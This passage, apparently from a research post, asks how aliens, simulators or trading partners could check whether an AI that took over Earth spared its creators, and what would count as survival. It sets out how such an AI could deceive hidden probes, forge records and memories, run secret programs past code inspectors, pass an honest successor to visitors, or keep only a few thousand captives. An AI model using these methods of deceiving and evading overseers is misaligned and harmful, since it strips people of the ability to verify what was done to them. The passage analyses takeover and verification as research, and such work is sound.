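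Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, set out the grabby aliens model and fitted it to astronomical observations. They estimate that each expanding civilisation will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. They put the density of galaxies at about 70 million per cubic gigaparsec (a cube with sides of 3.26 billion light years). If each civilisation's territory were a cube, its sides would therefore be about 370 million to 2.5 billion light years long, and neighbouring civilisations would typically start about that far apart.

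The table compares these distances with the distance to a much closer observer. Its figures are for an AI that spreads at 99 per cent of the speed of light. They do not include the expansion of the universe, which would change the figures for the most distant observers.

| Distance of observer | Time between the light and the AI | Array needed to see Earth's disc | Array needed to see details a metre wide |
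|---|---|---|---|
| 80 light years | 10 months | 40 kilometres | 3.4 astronomical units |
| 100 million light years | 1 million years | 0.3 astronomical units | 67 light years |
| 370 million light years | 3.7 million years | 1.2 astronomical units | 250 light years |
| 2.5 billion light years | 25 million years | 8 astronomical units | 1,700 light years |

Nearby observers could see much more but would have less time to act on it. Observers who were expanding towards Earth would also get less warning. If two civilisations 100 million light years apart began expanding towards each other on the same day at 99 per cent of the speed of light, the first light from Earth's takeover would reach the other side's frontier only about 250,000 years before the AI did.

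Light from before the takeover would show that the AI's creators had existed, and radio broadcasts might reveal a good deal about them. Aliens could question the humans they met about old songs, wars or football results, but the AI would have much of the same material in its archives and could teach it to recreated people. To detect recreated people, the aliens would need information the AI lacked. For example, the BBC wiped many of its television recordings from the 1960s and 1970s, and a distant receiver might conceivably have picked up the lost programmes. If the AI had invented replacements, the aliens could spot the difference, but this test wouldn't expose an AI that admitted the recordings were missing.

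None of these signals could show what happened to people afterwards. After the takeover, the AI controls the transmitters and could keep broadcasting news and drama with nobody alive to watch. The Sun's light would be harder to fake. If the AI enclosed the Sun to capture its energy, even an observer who couldn't pick out the Earth might see the visible light give way to waste heat. The Earth would freeze without sunlight, so the observer would know that people had either died or moved.

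An ordinary-looking Sun would prove much less. Oxygen in Earth's atmosphere would be evidence of plants rather than people. An observer relying on distant light could therefore more easily detect some AIs that killed their creators than confirm that an honest AI had spared them. An AI that wanted to avoid detection could leave the Sun and the plants alone, but it would then have to give up most of the resources that made the Earth worth taking.

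### A witness near Earth

A hidden alien probe in the solar system would provide much better evidence, because it could observe the takeover from close by and report it before the AI knew the probe was there. The AI couldn't stop a report once the probe had sent it.

Such a probe wouldn't need an enormous telescope. From the Moon, an array 260 metres wide could show details a metre across on Earth. A one-metre telescope there would be easier to hide and could show details about 260 metres across, enough to reveal whether a town's lights had gone out. From an orbit 500 kilometres up, a telescope 34 centimetres wide could show details a metre across. The probe could also pick up local radio traffic and compare it with its images.

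There is no evidence that any such probe exists. Hanson and colleagues reject the "zoo" hypothesis, on which aliens already surround us but hide. Their model allows for quiet civilisations, which do not expand, but these are probably rare unless very few of them become expanding ones. On the paper's middle estimate, we should expect at least one quiet civilisation in our galaxy's past only if there are more than 10,000 of them for every expanding one. To expect one to be active there now, the ratio would have to be above 10 million, assuming that each lasts a million years. The first figure matters more for probes, since a well-built probe might still work long after its makers had died.

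These estimates also assume that people would notice if they lived in alien-controlled territory. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the lack of conspicuous galaxy-wide civilisations doesn't rule out machines that spread quietly. It also mentions Davies and Wagner's suggestion that people search images of the Moon for alien artefacts. Such a search could find a probe left in the open, but a careful maker might bury it.

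The AI could search far more thoroughly than people can, and if it took the whole solar system apart for materials, it would probably find anything hidden there. But the probe might have finished its work by then. To gain much from killing people, the AI would have to do it early, before it had searched more than a small part of the solar system. It could try to deceive a probe it hadn't found by keeping the town lights on and staging radio conversations. To be safe, it would have to keep this up everywhere, because it wouldn't know where the probe was or what it could detect. If the AI did find the probe, it might learn how to send false reports in the probe's name, but these would have to agree with the true reports the probe had already sent.

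### Genes, graves and mud

Aliens who reached Earth could examine people's genomes. Two people chosen at random differ at roughly one in a thousand letters of their genomes, and a large population also has many rare variants. If the AI killed everyone and regrew humanity from 1,000 genomes, a variant carried by one person in a million would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. The new population would lack most of humanity's rare variants. Geneticists call a severe drop in the number of ancestors a bottleneck, and they can detect ancient ones by studying living people.

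A genetic bottleneck would show that most of humanity had left no descendants, but it wouldn't show whether the present population came from a vault or from a few survivors. The lack of a bottleneck would prove even less, because an AI that had stored everybody's genome could recreate the full range of variants. It could also learn how often mutations occur and write new genomes with realistic rare variants.

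An AI would find it harder to fake what people pass on to one another outside their genes. *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that spreads mainly within families, has infected people for so long that its strains reflect the history of human migration. A recreated population would need bacteria and genomes consistent with the same migration history, although an AI that had planned ahead could have stored the bacteria too.

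This evidence also fades. Each child has about 70 mutations that neither parent has. After 100 million years, or 4 million generations, two people would differ at nearly one DNA letter in ten because of mutations since the takeover, assuming mutation rates hadn't changed and nobody had edited their genes. That is almost a hundred times the variation that existed before the takeover. Aliens trying to reconstruct the original population would have to distinguish the original variation from these later mutations.

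Aliens could also look for evidence of the dead. If 8 billion people lived for 80 years each, about 100 million would die every year, or 100 trillion in a million years. An AI that claimed to have sustained a population of that size for a million years should be able to show some graves or explain what happened to the bodies. If it said that people were cremated, aliens could look for the crematoria. They could also look for the houses, rubbish and other things that so many people would leave behind.

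Mud on the floor of the open ocean builds up at roughly a centimetre every thousand years, so a million years would leave about ten metres. If soot, plastic and crop pollen suddenly disappeared from the layers, it might mean that people had died, or that they had found cleaner energy and stopped farming. The AI could support the second explanation by planting the right traces in the mud. It could also make material look older by mixing radioactive elements with the elements they decay into, in the right proportions, though it couldn't make them decay faster.

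Aliens might also arrive too late to examine the mud. Hanson and colleagues estimate that our descendants could meet another expanding civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Most of today's ocean floor is less than 200 million years old, because the Earth's plates carry old floor down into the mantle. The paper uses an estimate that Earth can support complex life for only about another 1.1 billion years. If aliens came after that and found no people on Earth, an honest AI might have a good explanation, such as having moved them somewhere safer.

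### Memories and archives

Living people could tell the aliens what had happened, but they might be sincere and still be wrong. In 1921, Bertrand Russell pointed out that it is logically possible for the world to have begun five minutes ago, with people who "remembered" an unreal past. A memory is a present state of the brain. If an AI could create that state directly, the person would have the same memory as someone who had lived through the events, and no lie detector would reveal the error. An AI that couldn't do this could raise children on a false history instead.

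An AI could also fake archives. A photograph normally supports a claim about the past because light from the scene produced it, but an AI could generate the same pixels without the scene. Forging a paper document would require suitable ink and fibres, and perhaps signs of wear.

Forgery is harder when separate traces have to agree. If a city flourished for a thousand years, its birth records, the wear on its stairs, the lead in its soil and the genes of people whose families lived there should all fit that history. Real events produce this agreement without anyone planning it. If a forger made 3,000 traces separately, with a one in 1,000 chance of a revealing mistake in each, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 95 per cent.

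A superintelligence probably wouldn't forge each trace separately. It could simulate the false history and derive every trace from it, so that birth records and worn stairs came from the same imaginary lives. Its mistakes would then depend mostly on how good the simulation was. More detailed checks would force it to run a more detailed simulation and alter more matter on Earth, which would take more resources. But even with thousands of checks, the forgery might still take fewer resources than sparing people.

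Aliens also couldn't treat every contradiction as proof of fraud. Honest witnesses disagree, clerks write down the wrong dates, and people forge documents for their own reasons. A history with none of these flaws would be suspicious. Aliens would need to know what a genuine human archive looked like to judge how many flaws to expect, and they might have to learn that from old radio broadcasts or from other species whose history they trusted.

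### Proving what code an AI runs

Aliens might learn more by examining the AI itself. Its memory could contain a record of what it did, and its code could show whether it was inclined to lie. Before relying on either, they would have to know that they were examining the AI that actually ran the planet.

*How could AIs see each other's source code*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, concerns the problem that an AI can easily send somebody a program without running that program itself. One participant answers that what a machine is running is a fact about the world, which observers can investigate. They might attach instruments to its processor, copy its memory and work out the code from that. The participant thinks this would be very hard but not impossible in principle.

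The code could also be hard to understand. *Joey Marcellino's Shortform* notes that a superintelligence's "source code" may be a neural network, a large mass of learned numbers, and that proving anything about it could be impractical. A reply questions whether superintelligences would still be neural networks after improving themselves for a long time. An AI could also act through something easier to check. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how powerful AIs might fail to cooperate, gives the example of subagents bound to instructions that others can audit.

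Even if inspectors can read an AI's program, it might not be the only one running. Another participant in *How could AIs see each other's source code* suggests that an AI could keep detailed logs, which inspectors would compare with the code and with the AI's visible behaviour. Inspectors might conclude from the logs that a particular program had run, but they couldn't rule out another running at the same time. An honest program could be answering their questions while a second program made the decisions.

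The participant proposes using up the AI's spare computing power. Suppose inspectors know that the AI can do 100 units of computation a second and that the honest program needs 60. They could give it puzzles that take the other 40 and are hard to solve but easy to check. If the AI solves them all on time, it should have no computing power left to run a second program.

This test works only if the inspectors know the AI's total computing power. An AI with 10 more units hidden elsewhere could pass and still run a small secret program. Critics in the discussion add that the AI might have found a faster way to solve the puzzles, or made the honest program look slower than it was. A deceptive AI can also simulate an honest one, so another participant suggests timing its answers in case the simulation adds a slight delay. That would require very precise knowledge of its hardware. The inspectors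 might never get a complete inventory of the AI's computers if they were spread across several star systems.

### Building a new machine together

Two AIs might avoid some of these problems by building a new machine together. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them to two companies that want to cooperate. The companies can trade, which requires bargaining and enforcing contracts, or they can merge. For AIs, merging would mean something like jointly building a third AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies.

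Tim Freeman, who discussed these questions with Dai on the SL4 mailing list, proposed a way for one AI to prove its code to another. Both AIs watch a new machine being built and check that it will run the agreed program. The first AI then gives the new machine all its resources and shuts down. In a merger, both AIs hand over their resources, and the new machine runs a program they chose together. In later discussions, this method is called secure joint construction.

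A machine that both sides had watched being built would be easier to check than an existing one, which would have to be searched for hidden parts. They could build it on neutral ground, where neither controlled the surroundings. They could make the handover less risky by programming the new machine to serve only the side that had transferred its resources if the other did not. But one side might still keep a secret reserve or build a rival elsewhere. To rule this out, the other side would again need to know everything it owned.

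A bigger drawback of joint construction, for aliens who want to know whether people survived, is that it can show how the new machine will behave but not how the old one behaved a million years earlier. Suppose the AI kills everyone, builds an honest successor with false memories of a happy human population, hands over the planet and erases itself. However thoroughly aliens inspected the successor's code and memory, they would find an honest mind that believed its predecessor had spared its creators.

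This successor would keep its promises, so an alien that only wanted a reliable trading partner might accept it. But an alien that rewards AIs for sparing their creators would still need evidence from outside the successor's mind.

### Dating a record

An AI might kill people and invent their later history only when it expected visitors. Time-stamping could prevent this. It relies on a hash, a short string of digits that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, and if the method is sound, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Someone who has only the hash can therefore check later whether the file has been changed.

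In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described how to use hashes to date digital documents. In one version, a time-stamping service gives each document a certificate that includes a hash of the previous certificate, so the certificates form a chain. If someone alters an old document, its hash no longer matches, and making it match again means recalculating every later link. The chain also fixes the order of the documents, so inserting a new one among them means redoing the links that follow.

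An AI that held the whole chain could redo its links. A million years of daily records would need about 365 million links, which an ordinary computer today could recalculate in minutes if the records were short. Haber and Stornetta recognised that someone might prepare a false chain long enough to satisfy any challenger. In practice, the chain passes through many customers who keep their own certificates, so a forger would need the help of every customer a challenger might ask. Haber and Stornetta also proposed a version without a central service, in which people chosen at random using the document's hash sign and date it.

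The company that grew out of their work began publishing a hash in the *New York Times* in 1995, so that anyone with an old copy could check the chain. This protects the chain well against a dishonest company, but not against an AI that controls every library and can reprint every newspaper. Any randomly chosen witness would also be in the AI's power.

A witness in space would be better. Before a takeover, people could broadcast the hash of a large archive, such as a census with genetic samples. A common hash takes only 32 bytes, so it could easily fit into the warning that Miller and avturchin want to send to other stars. Aliens who received the hash could later ask the AI for the archive and confirm that the AI hadn't altered it. They would then have a reliable description of the people who lived before the takeover, but they still wouldn't know what happened to them.

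Regular broadcasts after the takeover would make forgery harder but not impossible. A hash received on a certain date shows that the record is at least that old. The record could also include something nobody could have predicted, such as the changing brightness of a newly visible supernova, to show that it isn't older than its stated date. Kidnappers do much the same when they photograph a hostage with that day's newspaper.

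An AI could still write a false record every day and broadcast its hash on time. But it would have to start immediately and keep to what it had written, even if it later learned that the aliens had a probe on the Moon or knew more about human biology than it had expected. An AI that waited until it had found an audience would have no early hashes to show. Aliens should be careful about treating missing hashes as proof of guilt, though, because an AI that had really spared people might never have thought of sending any.

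| Check | What it could prove | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Light from before the takeover | The creators existed and had certain customs | It contains nothing about their later treatment |
| Light from after the takeover | The Sun or Earth changed in a way that would endanger people | False broadcasts, or leaving the visible signs of life in place |
| Hidden probe nearby | What happened on Earth, as far as the probe could see | No probe exists, or the AI finds or deceives it in time |
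| Genes | The population passed through a bottleneck | A complete genome store, artificial variants or enough time |
| Graves and sediments | People lived and died there for a long period | Planted traces, or the loss of the original rock and mud |
| Testimony and archives | What people believe and what the records contain | False memories and records drawn from one simulated history |
| Inspection of code and memory | A particular program ran on a particular machine | Hidden computers, or a successor that believes a false history |
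| Joint construction | How the new machine will behave | Secret reserves; it also leaves the past unproven |
| Time-stamps | A record existed by a certain date | Control of every witness, or a false record written at the time |

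## Whether simulated or recreated people would count

Suppose an AI scans the brain of Ana, one of its creators, kills her, and ten years later runs the scan on a computer. The resulting software has Ana's memories. The AI admits all this to an outside party that rewards AIs for treating their creators well. What the AI has earned depends on whether the software is conscious, whether it is Ana, and whether the party cared about Ana in particular. The party couldn't settle these questions by gathering more evidence.

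In the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, one commenter says "dying" isn't really meaningful once an AI can remake brains from scratch. The commenter still thinks "literally everyone you know dies" is a more accurate description of a takeover than a story about copies surviving somewhere else.

### Is the software conscious?

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from whether it would be the same person as the original. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Nobody has a "consciousness meter" that could detect this, and Chalmers argues that even with a complete physical description of a mouse, we don't appear to be able to tell whether there is anything it is like to be one.

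Biological theorists think that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a computer organised in the right way could be conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but nobody knows how neurons do it either.

Chalmers supports his view with a thought experiment. Suppose that instead of killing Ana, the AI replaces her neurons one at a time with tiny circuits that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. She behaves just as she would have otherwise, and still says she is conscious. If her experience vanished suddenly, a single neuron, or part of one, would make the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded, she might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed.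 Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible, so he concludes that her experience would continue throughout. He thinks simulated consciousness would be real consciousness, just as a simulated computer is a real computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

A biological theorist could reply that Ana might indeed be badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers's argument also assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, and it applies only to copies organised like the original brain. An AI might instead train a program on Ana's messages and recordings until her friends couldn't tell it from her. If the program worked nothing like a brain, the argument would give no reason to think it was conscious.

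Asking the copy whether it is conscious wouldn't help. In a dispute under his post, Matolcsi says he knows that he is conscious, but an AI can't know this about him. A commenter compares him to a program that can find out the colour of its server rack only by calling a function. The function always returns "blue", but it might do so even if the rack were red. Similarly, a being with no experiences could check whether it was conscious and always conclude that it was. Another commenter replies that such a being would have no beliefs in the first-person sense, so anyone who really has them can tell the difference. Even if that is right, an outsider would hear the same answer from a conscious being and from one with no experiences.

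Matolcsi would rely on his superintelligent advisers to judge whether uploads had experiences like ours. They could compare an upload with a brain in as much detail as they liked. But if Chalmers is right that physical knowledge alone doesn't settle whether an upload has such experiences, they would also need a theory of consciousness, and the AI would have to guess which one they held.

The AI could avoid this problem by growing a living body with a brain that matched the scan. Biological theorists would then have no special reason to doubt that the person was conscious, though they might still doubt that she was Ana. Walker (2011) argues in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that uploading a person and moving them into another body raise equally difficult problems of identity.

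### Is it Ana?

Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two different balls. The philosopher Derek Parfit uses this example in *The Unimportance of Identity* to distinguish being exactly alike from being one and the same thing. A perfect copy of Ana would be exactly like her, but it might still be someone else.

Chalmers gives an argument on each side. The argument that the copy would not be Ana supposes that the AI had scanned her without harming her and started the copy the next day. The woman at home, with Ana's house and friends, still seems to be Ana, and the copy seems to be somebody new. If so, it is hard to see how killing the woman at home could turn the copy into Ana.

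One possible answer is that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely. The woman at home would then be Ana until she died, after which the copy would be Ana. This makes Ana's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. It could also depend on how many copies the AI runs, because if two were equally good, neither would be the closest.

The opposing argument returns to gradual replacement. If the AI replaced 1 per cent of Ana's brain each month, she would seem to be the same person after every month, even the hundredth, when none of the original was left. It isn't obvious that this would change if the AI replaced her brain in hours, in seconds or all at once. A sceptic can reply that she survives only because of the stages in between. Replacing a ship's planks one by one arguably leaves the same ship, but building a duplicate from scratch produces a new one.

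Chalmers isn't sure which argument is right. He leans towards thinking that he would survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate to undergo it. He is reasonably confident that he would survive gradual uploading. An AI dealing with a party that shared his views could therefore replace people's neurons gradually while they were awake. If this took only hours, the AI would still avoid most of the delay that sparing people might cause.

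The ten-year gap makes less difference than one might expect. Chalmers compares reviving a preserved brain to waking someone from a long coma, and thinks that running a delayed scan raises much the same questions as running one immediately. He also considers rebuilding people from brain scans and other records, such as videos, writings, genetic material and testimony from people who knew them. Human brains can vary only so much, so he thinks a superintelligence might be able to reconstruct much of a person from limited information. An optimist would say that Einstein, rebuilt this way, had woken up, while a pessimist would call the result a copy. But if several versions of Ana fitted the records equally well, the AI would have to pick one, and nobody could check its choice against the original.

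Even a perfect copy of a person would be someone else under a biological view of identity. Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, defends the view that each of us is a human animal. If Ana is sitting in a chair, thinking, there is also a human animal in the chair, and it is thinking because it has a working brain. Unless there are two thinkers in the chair, Ana is that animal. Olson calls this view "deeply unpopular". Parfit instead holds that a person is only the part of the animal that thinks, but Olson (2015) argues that this creates other problems.

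If Ana is an animal, she died when the animal did. A fax reproduces a letter's words elsewhere, but the sheet of paper stays where it was. Olson (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, similarly questions whether transferring information could move a human being into a computer. A party that accepted this view might still give the AI credit for freezing Ana's body and reviving it, since the revived animal could be the same one.

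The 2009 PhilPapers survey asked 931 professional philosophers about a machine that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. As Chalmers reports, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 per cent that the person dies. Among those who held a biological view of identity, 12 per cent favoured the view that the person survives, and 70 per cent that the person dies.

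### Does it have to be Ana?

In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues that what matters is whether someone in the future has the right psychological links to him, such as shared memories and intentions, even if that person isn't really him. He imagines a scanner that destroys his brain and body and sends the blueprint to Mars, where another machine builds a replica. In a second version, the scanner leaves him alive, but he learns that he is about to die. His replica tells him not to worry, because it will look after his children and write the book he has planned. Parfit (1987) concludes that this prospect is "about as good as ordinary survival".

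By this standard, the software gives Ana most of what she could want from survival. But Parfit's replica takes over immediately, while Ana's stays switched off for ten years. If her children were still alive, they would have grown up without her. If the AI had scanned the whole family on the same day, it could restart them together, and they would have missed ten years of history but no part of each other's lives. So the AI might have to restore families and friendships, as well as individual minds, to satisfy a party that agreed with Parfit.

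Parfit holds that the effect matters and the cause doesn't. One objection, in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that causes can matter too, because kind words mean less if the speaker only wants to avoid hurting your feelings. In the same way, a party might care whether a person had lived through the past ten years or an AI had killed and restored her. *The Tale Parfit Tells* (Read, 2015) challenges Parfit with *The Prestige*, a novel and film about a magician with a duplicating machine. In the film, the machine copies the magician at every performance, and one of the two men drowns. An audience that knew this might be horrified, even though someone with all the magician's memories always survives.

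Some people are stricter about identity than Parfit. Soares remembers a friend who tossed a quantum coin to decide who would get a treat. The friend lost, and mourned that the version of them in the branch where the coin landed the other way, whom they considered a different person, would get to eat it.

### What the party wanted

What the AI has to provide depends on which of these views the party holds.

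| The party's view | Its verdict on Ana | What the AI would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Only living things can be conscious | Nobody woke up | People with living bodies |
| A person is an animal | Ana died, and someone else may have woken up | The original bodies, kept alive or successfully revived |
| A person survives only through unbroken stages | Ana died, and someone like her woke up | Gradual replacement, at most |
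| A person survives as their closest continuer | Ana survived | One accurate copy running, with no equal rival |
| Psychological links matter, whether or not identity is preserved | What mattered about her survival was preserved | Any accurate copy, as long as somebody runs it |

A party that couldn't decide between these views might reduce the reward to reflect its doubts. Suppose it thinks the software has an 80 per cent chance of being conscious and, if conscious, a 50 per cent chance of being Ana. If it cares only about Ana, the software is worth 40 per cent as much to it as the living woman. If it values a conscious copy who isn't Ana half as much as Ana, the figure rises to 60 per cent.

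Matolcsi's lower rate for uploads would apply even if his advisers vouched that the uploads had experiences, because he wants people to stay physically alive. An AI could improve its scans and prove a theory of consciousness and still not earn the full reward.

A commenter on his post thinks that anyone who accepts copies should ask for much less. The party could simulate the same people itself afterward, so it would only need to persuade AIs to kill people painlessly and instantly, and the AIs wouldn't have to preserve anything.

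Another party might want the human species to continue without caring who belonged to it. People grown from stored genomes would then be enough, even though none of them would remember being Ana. Simulated people might not be enough, however accurate the simulation, if the party thought of a species as a population of living organisms.

Another commenter doubts that a wish like this gives anyone a consistent reason to save one particular Earth. If the party wants at least one human society to exist, it already has what it wants as long as the universe is large enough to contain others. If it wants as many as possible, it should ask AIs to create more Earths instead of just sparing this one. The commenter suspects that people feel as if there were only one of them even when their own theories imply many.

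If a party wanted only information, the AI would have done enough once it finished the scan, so the questions about consciousness and identity would not affect the reward.

### Imitation humans

Matolcsi would prefer to fill his test simulations with unconscious imitations of people, or with volunteers. If the AI would notice the difference, he would use conscious people and give them an afterlife good enough to make them grateful for having existed. He admits that some people doubt that every harm can be made up for. But he can't replace the AI with an unconscious imitation, because if simulators never ran conscious AIs, a conscious AI in base reality would know that it wasn't in a test.

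By Chalmers's argument, a simulated human organised just like a real one would probably be conscious, which makes these imitations harder to build. The simulators would need something that behaved like a person but worked differently inside. They would also have to show the AI a convincing brain if it cut open a skull.

If simulators can fool an AI with simulated people who aren't conscious, an AI might try to fool aliens in a similar way. It could kill everyone and fill the Earth with bodies that talked and laughed but felt nothing. Aliens who visited and came to like them would also have no way to measure whether they were conscious.

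But the AI would have a harder job than the simulators. An AI in a test mostly pursues its reward, so it has no need for the people around it to feel anything, as long as it can't tell that its world is a simulation. However, Matolcsi thinks an AI with strong wishes about humans might lose interest in them on learning that they were actors. Alien visitors who care about human experience, by contrast, have a reason to examine the minds of the people they meet. They would also bring their own instruments, whereas the simulators control everything the tested AI senses and could even alter its thoughts. The simulators only have to keep up the illusion until that AI has bound itself, while an AI that wanted to fool aliens would have to be ready whenever they arrived.

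An AI couldn't use this trick on simulators who can read everything in its world, because they would see that it had replaced brains with programs that worked differently. They might still be unsure whether an accurate copy of a brain would count, but the AI would probably be unsure too, so it could offer the copy in good faith.

Imitation humans also complicate Matolcsi's offer to reward an AI for uploading people. If the people in a test feel nothing, accurate uploads of them presumably feel nothing either, and the AI would fail his condition however well it uploaded them. To judge the AI fairly, the simulators would have to work out whether its method would have preserved real people's experiences.

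## What kind of survival each motive would secure

An AI that spares people only for a reward has no reason to do more for them than the reward requires. If it expected visitors who would ask to meet its makers, it could move 5,000 healthy, articulate people to a comfortable space habitat and then dismantle the Earth, killing everyone else. The visitors would meet real humans who could truthfully say that the AI had always looked after them, even though only one in 1.6 million of the people alive at the takeover had survived.

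### The least that would earn a reward

The table shows how each audience would probably respond to each substitute. It assumes simulators who reward the AI on Matolcsi's terms, an acausal partner that predicts well, and aliens who either care how AIs treat their makers or would like to buy some humans. A response is marked "stated" if some writer describes it and "inferred" if it follows from what the audience can see or wants.

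| Offering | Simulators | Acausal partner | Alien observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged record | At most a server to run on, because they see the killing (stated) | Nothing, because the record never reaches the partner (inferred) | The full reward, unless they detect the forgery (stated) |
| Stored copy | Nothing, because they pay only for uploads that run (inferred) | Perhaps something, if the partner prefers humanity in stasis (stated) | A price from collectors or rescuers (stated) |
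| Simulated people | Two planets, if the uploads have experiences (stated) | Little, because the partner could run them at home (inferred) | A price from buyers who want minds and don't need bodies (inferred) |
| Recreated people | Probably nothing, because the originals died (inferred) | Perhaps something, if it cares about the species and not its members (inferred) | Less than for survivors, if they can tell the difference (stated) |
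| Small living remnant | Two planets, if the people stay free for good (stated) | A share of the reward, if the partner counts survivors (inferred) | Perhaps the full reward, if they don't ask how many people there were (inferred) |

The acausal partner's responses are the least certain, because most of the debate about such trades is about whether they could happen at all, not what they would secure.

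The more a substitute saves the AI, the more tempting it is. Ryan Greenblatt guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that leaving the Earth intact would take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth, and keeping them alive in shelters somewhere in between. He explained in a reply to a commenter that the main loss in each case is time. The AI could build up its industry at full speed, pause to move everyone into shelters, and then carry on. He thought that this pause would probably last less than a month, that scanning everyone for upload would take about as long, and that leaving the Earth intact would probably delay the AI by less than a year.

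If he is right, an AI saves little time by uploading all 8 billion people instead of sheltering them. It saves more time by dealing with only a few thousand.

### How many people

A critic of the open letter by Miller and his co-authors accepts some of their reasons for keeping humans around, but says the AI wouldn't need billions of them, just as conserving three-toed sloths doesn't take a billion sloths. The critic says a few thousand humans would do if they were genetically varied enough to sustain a population.

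The critic also thinks a small group would be safer for the AI. People on an Earthlike planet need only clean water, shelter and food to survive, while robots depend on dozens of elements and long supply chains that people could sabotage. In a habitat, the AI could put down a revolt by cutting off the air or releasing a sedative. Under this plan, the AI would eventually sterilise the Earth so that nobody could build a rival there.

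An audience can prevent this by rewarding the AI in proportion to the number of survivors. Suppose that leaving the Earth intact means giving up one unit of resources, and that a habitat for 5,000 people takes almost none. If the audience gives 10 units for any surviving population, the AI gains almost 10 from the habitat and only 9 from leaving everyone alone. But if the audience gives 10 units for the whole population and a proportionate share for part of it, the AI receives about six millionths of a unit for the habitat and still gains 9 from leaving everyone alone.

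Matolcsi's offer of two planets for any free remnant is the same however many people the AI spares, so it gives the AI no added reason to spare more than a small group. Aliens could scale the reward to the share of people spared only if they knew how many there had been, which they might learn from old broadcasts.

Counting people might not be enough if the AI cared about other animals too. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that an AI that valued whales and chimpanzees as highly as humans would find it much harder to protect them all, because it would have to keep whole ecosystems working. Greenblatt thinks an AI would more naturally care most about humans. An outside party that cared only about humans would avoid the problem, but it might reward an AI that left people alive and destroyed the rest of nature.

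### Which people

Aliens who arrived several centuries after the takeover would find none of the original people alive, unless the AI had extended their lives. They could reward the AI for letting a population continue, but they would have to rely on records to learn how the original people had died.

An AI that didn't mind a long delay might reduce the population without killing anyone, by sterilising all but 5,000 people and waiting for the others to die of old age. By Ord's figure, waiting 100 years would put about 300 galaxies out of reach. An audience that counted killings would find none, but one that wanted people to live freely would object to the sterilisation.

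Some buyers might want the original people but have no interest in letting them live. In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, a commenter suggests that aliens who cared about humanity might prefer a pristine copy in stasis to a "stunted" population that had developed for millions of years in poor conditions. Others might want such a copy out of curiosity. The AI could satisfy these buyers by preserving every individual without waking anyone. The commenter adds that a copy would appeal to more buyers, because the AI could still rebuild the solar system for anyone who wanted people living in it. The AI would lose only buyers who insisted on an uninterrupted history.

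Greenblatt replies that he would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans that they would consider about as bad as being killed. He expects much of the effort to keep people alive to come from parties that want to satisfy people's own preferences. The commenter thinks aliens could want so many different things that their wishes probably wouldn't match those of people alive today. Aliens might be kind to humans as a person might be kind to a tree, without supposing that the tree had plans for its life.

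I find Greenblatt's reply more persuasive for humans in other branches than for aliens. Other humans would have some idea of which fates people here would consider as bad as death, and some would fear the same fates. An alien collector might have no reason to find out what those fates are.

### Freedom

Even under Matolcsi's terms, which guarantee people their freedom, the AI would keep control of anything that could threaten its position, because it would have to stop people from building another dangerous AI.

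Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would be unfree even under a kind AI. It would dominate them as long as it could interfere in their choices without having to consider their interests. He writes, "The pets of kind owners are still pets." A binding commitment might meet part of this objection, because it would stop the AI from doing whatever it liked to people. But the AI would still judge which technologies were dangerous, and the people it governed couldn't overrule it.

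By Sparrow's standard, people who really survived under an AI may not be free either. An audience that shared his view would have to ask the AI to hand back control, which would require a far larger reward.

The right to have children shows how hard it would be to define freedom in such a deal. The critic of the open letter notes that a well-fed population might keep growing unless the AI imposed limits that people found humiliating. A population growing by 1 per cent a year would be about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 years. Greenblatt thinks a patient AI could give people a whole star for less than one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of its resources. But even the Sun's entire output, about 2 billion times what reaches the Earth, would support this growth for only about 2,200 years. In a deal meant to last a billion years, either people or the AI would have to limit the population.

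Aliens who only wanted to see contented humans would not need to ask for any of these freedoms. They might prefer the habitat with the concert hall to an Earth where people quarrelled and made mistakes.

### How good the lives would be

A commenter on the open letter worried that it might lower the risk of extinction only by raising the risk of immense suffering, though the commenter wasn't confident that it would change either risk much. The letter asks the AI to keep people in a state no worse than today's, but few of its arguments depend on people being kept that well. An AI that kept humans in case they proved useful could keep them in misery, as long as the misery didn't make them less useful.

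One reply is that the audience can demand human welfare as well as survival. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes a rule that would give an AI a reason to "provide decent lives for us", and Matolcsi's bonus for improving the Earth would do so too.

An AI that had decided to keep people alive might need few resources to meet such a demand. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which humans survive but control only the resources an AI gives them. If the AI is powerful enough to have nothing to fear from people, it can easily let them flourish within those limits. The argument depends on the AI caring enough about humans to save them from extinction when doing so is easy. An outside reward could also lead an AI that didn't care about people to save them, but they would then get only the parts of a good life that the audience asked for.

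The audience would also have to decide how to measure welfare. If visitors asked everyone in the habitat whether they were happy, the first generation might still be grieving for the billions who died, but the critic of the open letter expects captives to be unhappy for only a few generations. Their descendants, who had never known anything else, might honestly say that they were content. Visitors who also asked whether the original population would have accepted this life might learn that it would not have.

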